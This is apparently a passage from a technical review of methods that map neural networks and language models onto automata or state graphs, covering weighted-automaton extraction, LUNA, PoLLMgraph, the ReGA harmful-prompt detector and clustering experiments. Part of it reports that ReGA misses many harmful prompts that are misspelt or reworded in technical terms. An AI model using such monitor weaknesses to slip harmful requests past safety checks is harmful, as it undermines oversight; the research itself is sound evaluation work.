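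To turn the recurrent network into a weighted automaton, Agarwal and colleagues make a table with a row for every possible beginning of an input and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. Each entry is the network's output for that beginning followed by that ending. They use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find a small set of patterns that reproduces the table as closely as possible. These patterns become the automaton's states.

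The table grows very quickly. With the news vocabulary of 20,317 words, and beginnings and endings limited to one word each, there are 20,318 beginnings, including the empty one, and as many endings. Filling the table takes about 413 million evaluations of texts no longer than two words. The procedure then fills another table for each word in the vocabulary, inserting that word between every beginning and ending, which takes about 8.4 trillion more evaluations. At a million evaluations per second, the first table would take seven minutes and the rest about 97 days.

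Agarwal and colleagues say they have not tested the method on real transformers because it takes too much computation, and they mention sampling as a way to reduce this. But a sample of beginnings and endings from real titles would again contain few rare words or unusual combinations. Altered sentences could add some, since a developer can cut each one at any point to get a new beginning and a new ending. The approximation would still depend on which pieces the developer chose.

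### Maps of large language models

Other researchers have clustered the hidden states of large language models directly. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this with Alpaca, Llama 2 and CodeLlama. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model produces 131,072 numbers for each token across its layers, so the team compressed each token's vector before assigning it to a cluster or grid cell. Their 180 settings included grids of 125 to about 577 billion cells, and their data could have reached only a tiny share of the cells in the largest grids. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) uses similar clusters and grids to study when language models make false statements.

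Song and colleagues also tested their maps on film reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, and on texts changed by five word-level attacks. In about half of the settings for Alpaca and Llama 2, the transition probabilities differed significantly between altered and ordinary text. Chance would produce such a difference in about 5% of settings, so altered text seems to take these models through less common transitions. But many of the maps did not show the difference, and with thousands of texts even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

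In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) built much smaller maps to detect harmful requests. They compressed the vectors from a model's middle layer to eight dimensions and grouped them into 32 states. Each state's score is the share of its inputs that were safe, and each transition's score is its probability in safe text. A low total marks a request as harmful. Across six language models, a randomly chosen safe prompt scored higher than a harmful one about 97.5% of the time.

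ReGA uses one transition matrix for all tokens instead of one per word. Wei, Wu and Sun say that language models' vocabularies are too large for separate matrices. But Llama 2, one of the models they tested, has 32,000 tokens. With 32 states, separate matrices would have 1,024,000 rows in total, only about a quarter more than the news map, so the number of rows alone doesn't rule them out, though many newer models have much larger vocabularies. A single matrix avoids most missing rows, but it can't show how the model responds to a particular word such as "appreciate".

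ReGA caught 81% to 93% of harmful prompts in three ordinary collections, but only 40% of those with misspellings and 40% of those reworded in technical terms. The rewritten requests came from a different collection, SorryBench, so the choice of requests may explain much of the gap. When Wei, Wu and Sun grouped SorryBench requests by subject instead, ReGA caught between 36% and 76%, depending on the subject. Missing a misspelt request also doesn't necessarily mean that the map is inaccurate, because the language model may not have represented the request as harmful.

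An example from the ReGA paper also shows why an unusual transition isn't necessarily a fault. The question "How to sing a song without drawing attention?" takes the model through transitions with probabilities of only 0.01 and 0.02, but ReGA still accepts it because the states along the way are mostly safe.

A detector like this relies on its map containing little text that is unusual but harmless. Adding altered sentences to the map would make some unusual transitions look normal. That could help a developer describe the model, but it could also make suspicious requests harder to detect, so the developer would need a separate map for each purpose.

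### Do the clusters correspond to real states?

X's tests on an artificial process with four known states also covered cases where clustering fails. At each step, the current state produces one of six symbols, and X varied how clearly the symbols reveal the state. In the easy setting, three of the states each produce one particular symbol 72% to 78% of the time, so the symbols usually reveal the state. In the hard setting, no state produces any symbol more than 25% of the time.

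X trained five small transformers in each of three settings, and all 15 came close to the best possible predictions. The first three result columns below show the average divergence between the true transition matrix and the one estimated from clusters of activations. A divergence of zero is a perfect match.

He also replaced a network's activation with one from another sequence. If the clusters work as states, a replacement from the same cluster should hardly change the network's prediction, while one from another cluster should change it more. The last two columns show how much the prediction changed.

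| Setting | Matrix error, trained | Matrix error, untrained | Matrix error, random states | Change, same cluster | Change, different cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

In the hard setting, the transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible, but the transition matrix computed from their clusters was no better than one computed from random states. So a developer can't assume an accurate classifier has a reliable map. The untrained networks probably did well in the easy setting because their activations already contained the revealing symbols. A developer should therefore also compare a trained classifier's map with an untrained one's.

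X also checked whether the current state was enough to predict the next one. In the easy setting, knowing the current state reduced the average prediction loss from 1.371 to 1.266 nats, and adding the previous state reduced it only to 1.256. In the hard setting, knowing the current state hardly helped. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which maps the steps of AI agents, such as plans and tool calls, includes a similar test in its procedure. On a news map, a large improvement from adding the previous state would mean that the abstract states leave out information the classifier uses.

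These experiments were easier than mapping a real classifier in one respect, because X knew how many states to look for and used the true states to name the clusters. He says the results don't support treating large language models as state machines.

A version of his replacement test would work on altered sentences, and it needs only the classifier's outputs. The developer takes the beginnings of an ordinary sentence and an altered one that have reached the same abstract state, adds the same next word to both, and checks whether they move to the same state. The developer then does the same with pairs of ordinary beginnings for comparison. If the ordinary pairs move to the same state 80% of the time but the mixed pairs do so only 55% of the time, the altered sentences are a poor guide to ordinary text, and the developer should count transitions from the two kinds of sentence separately.
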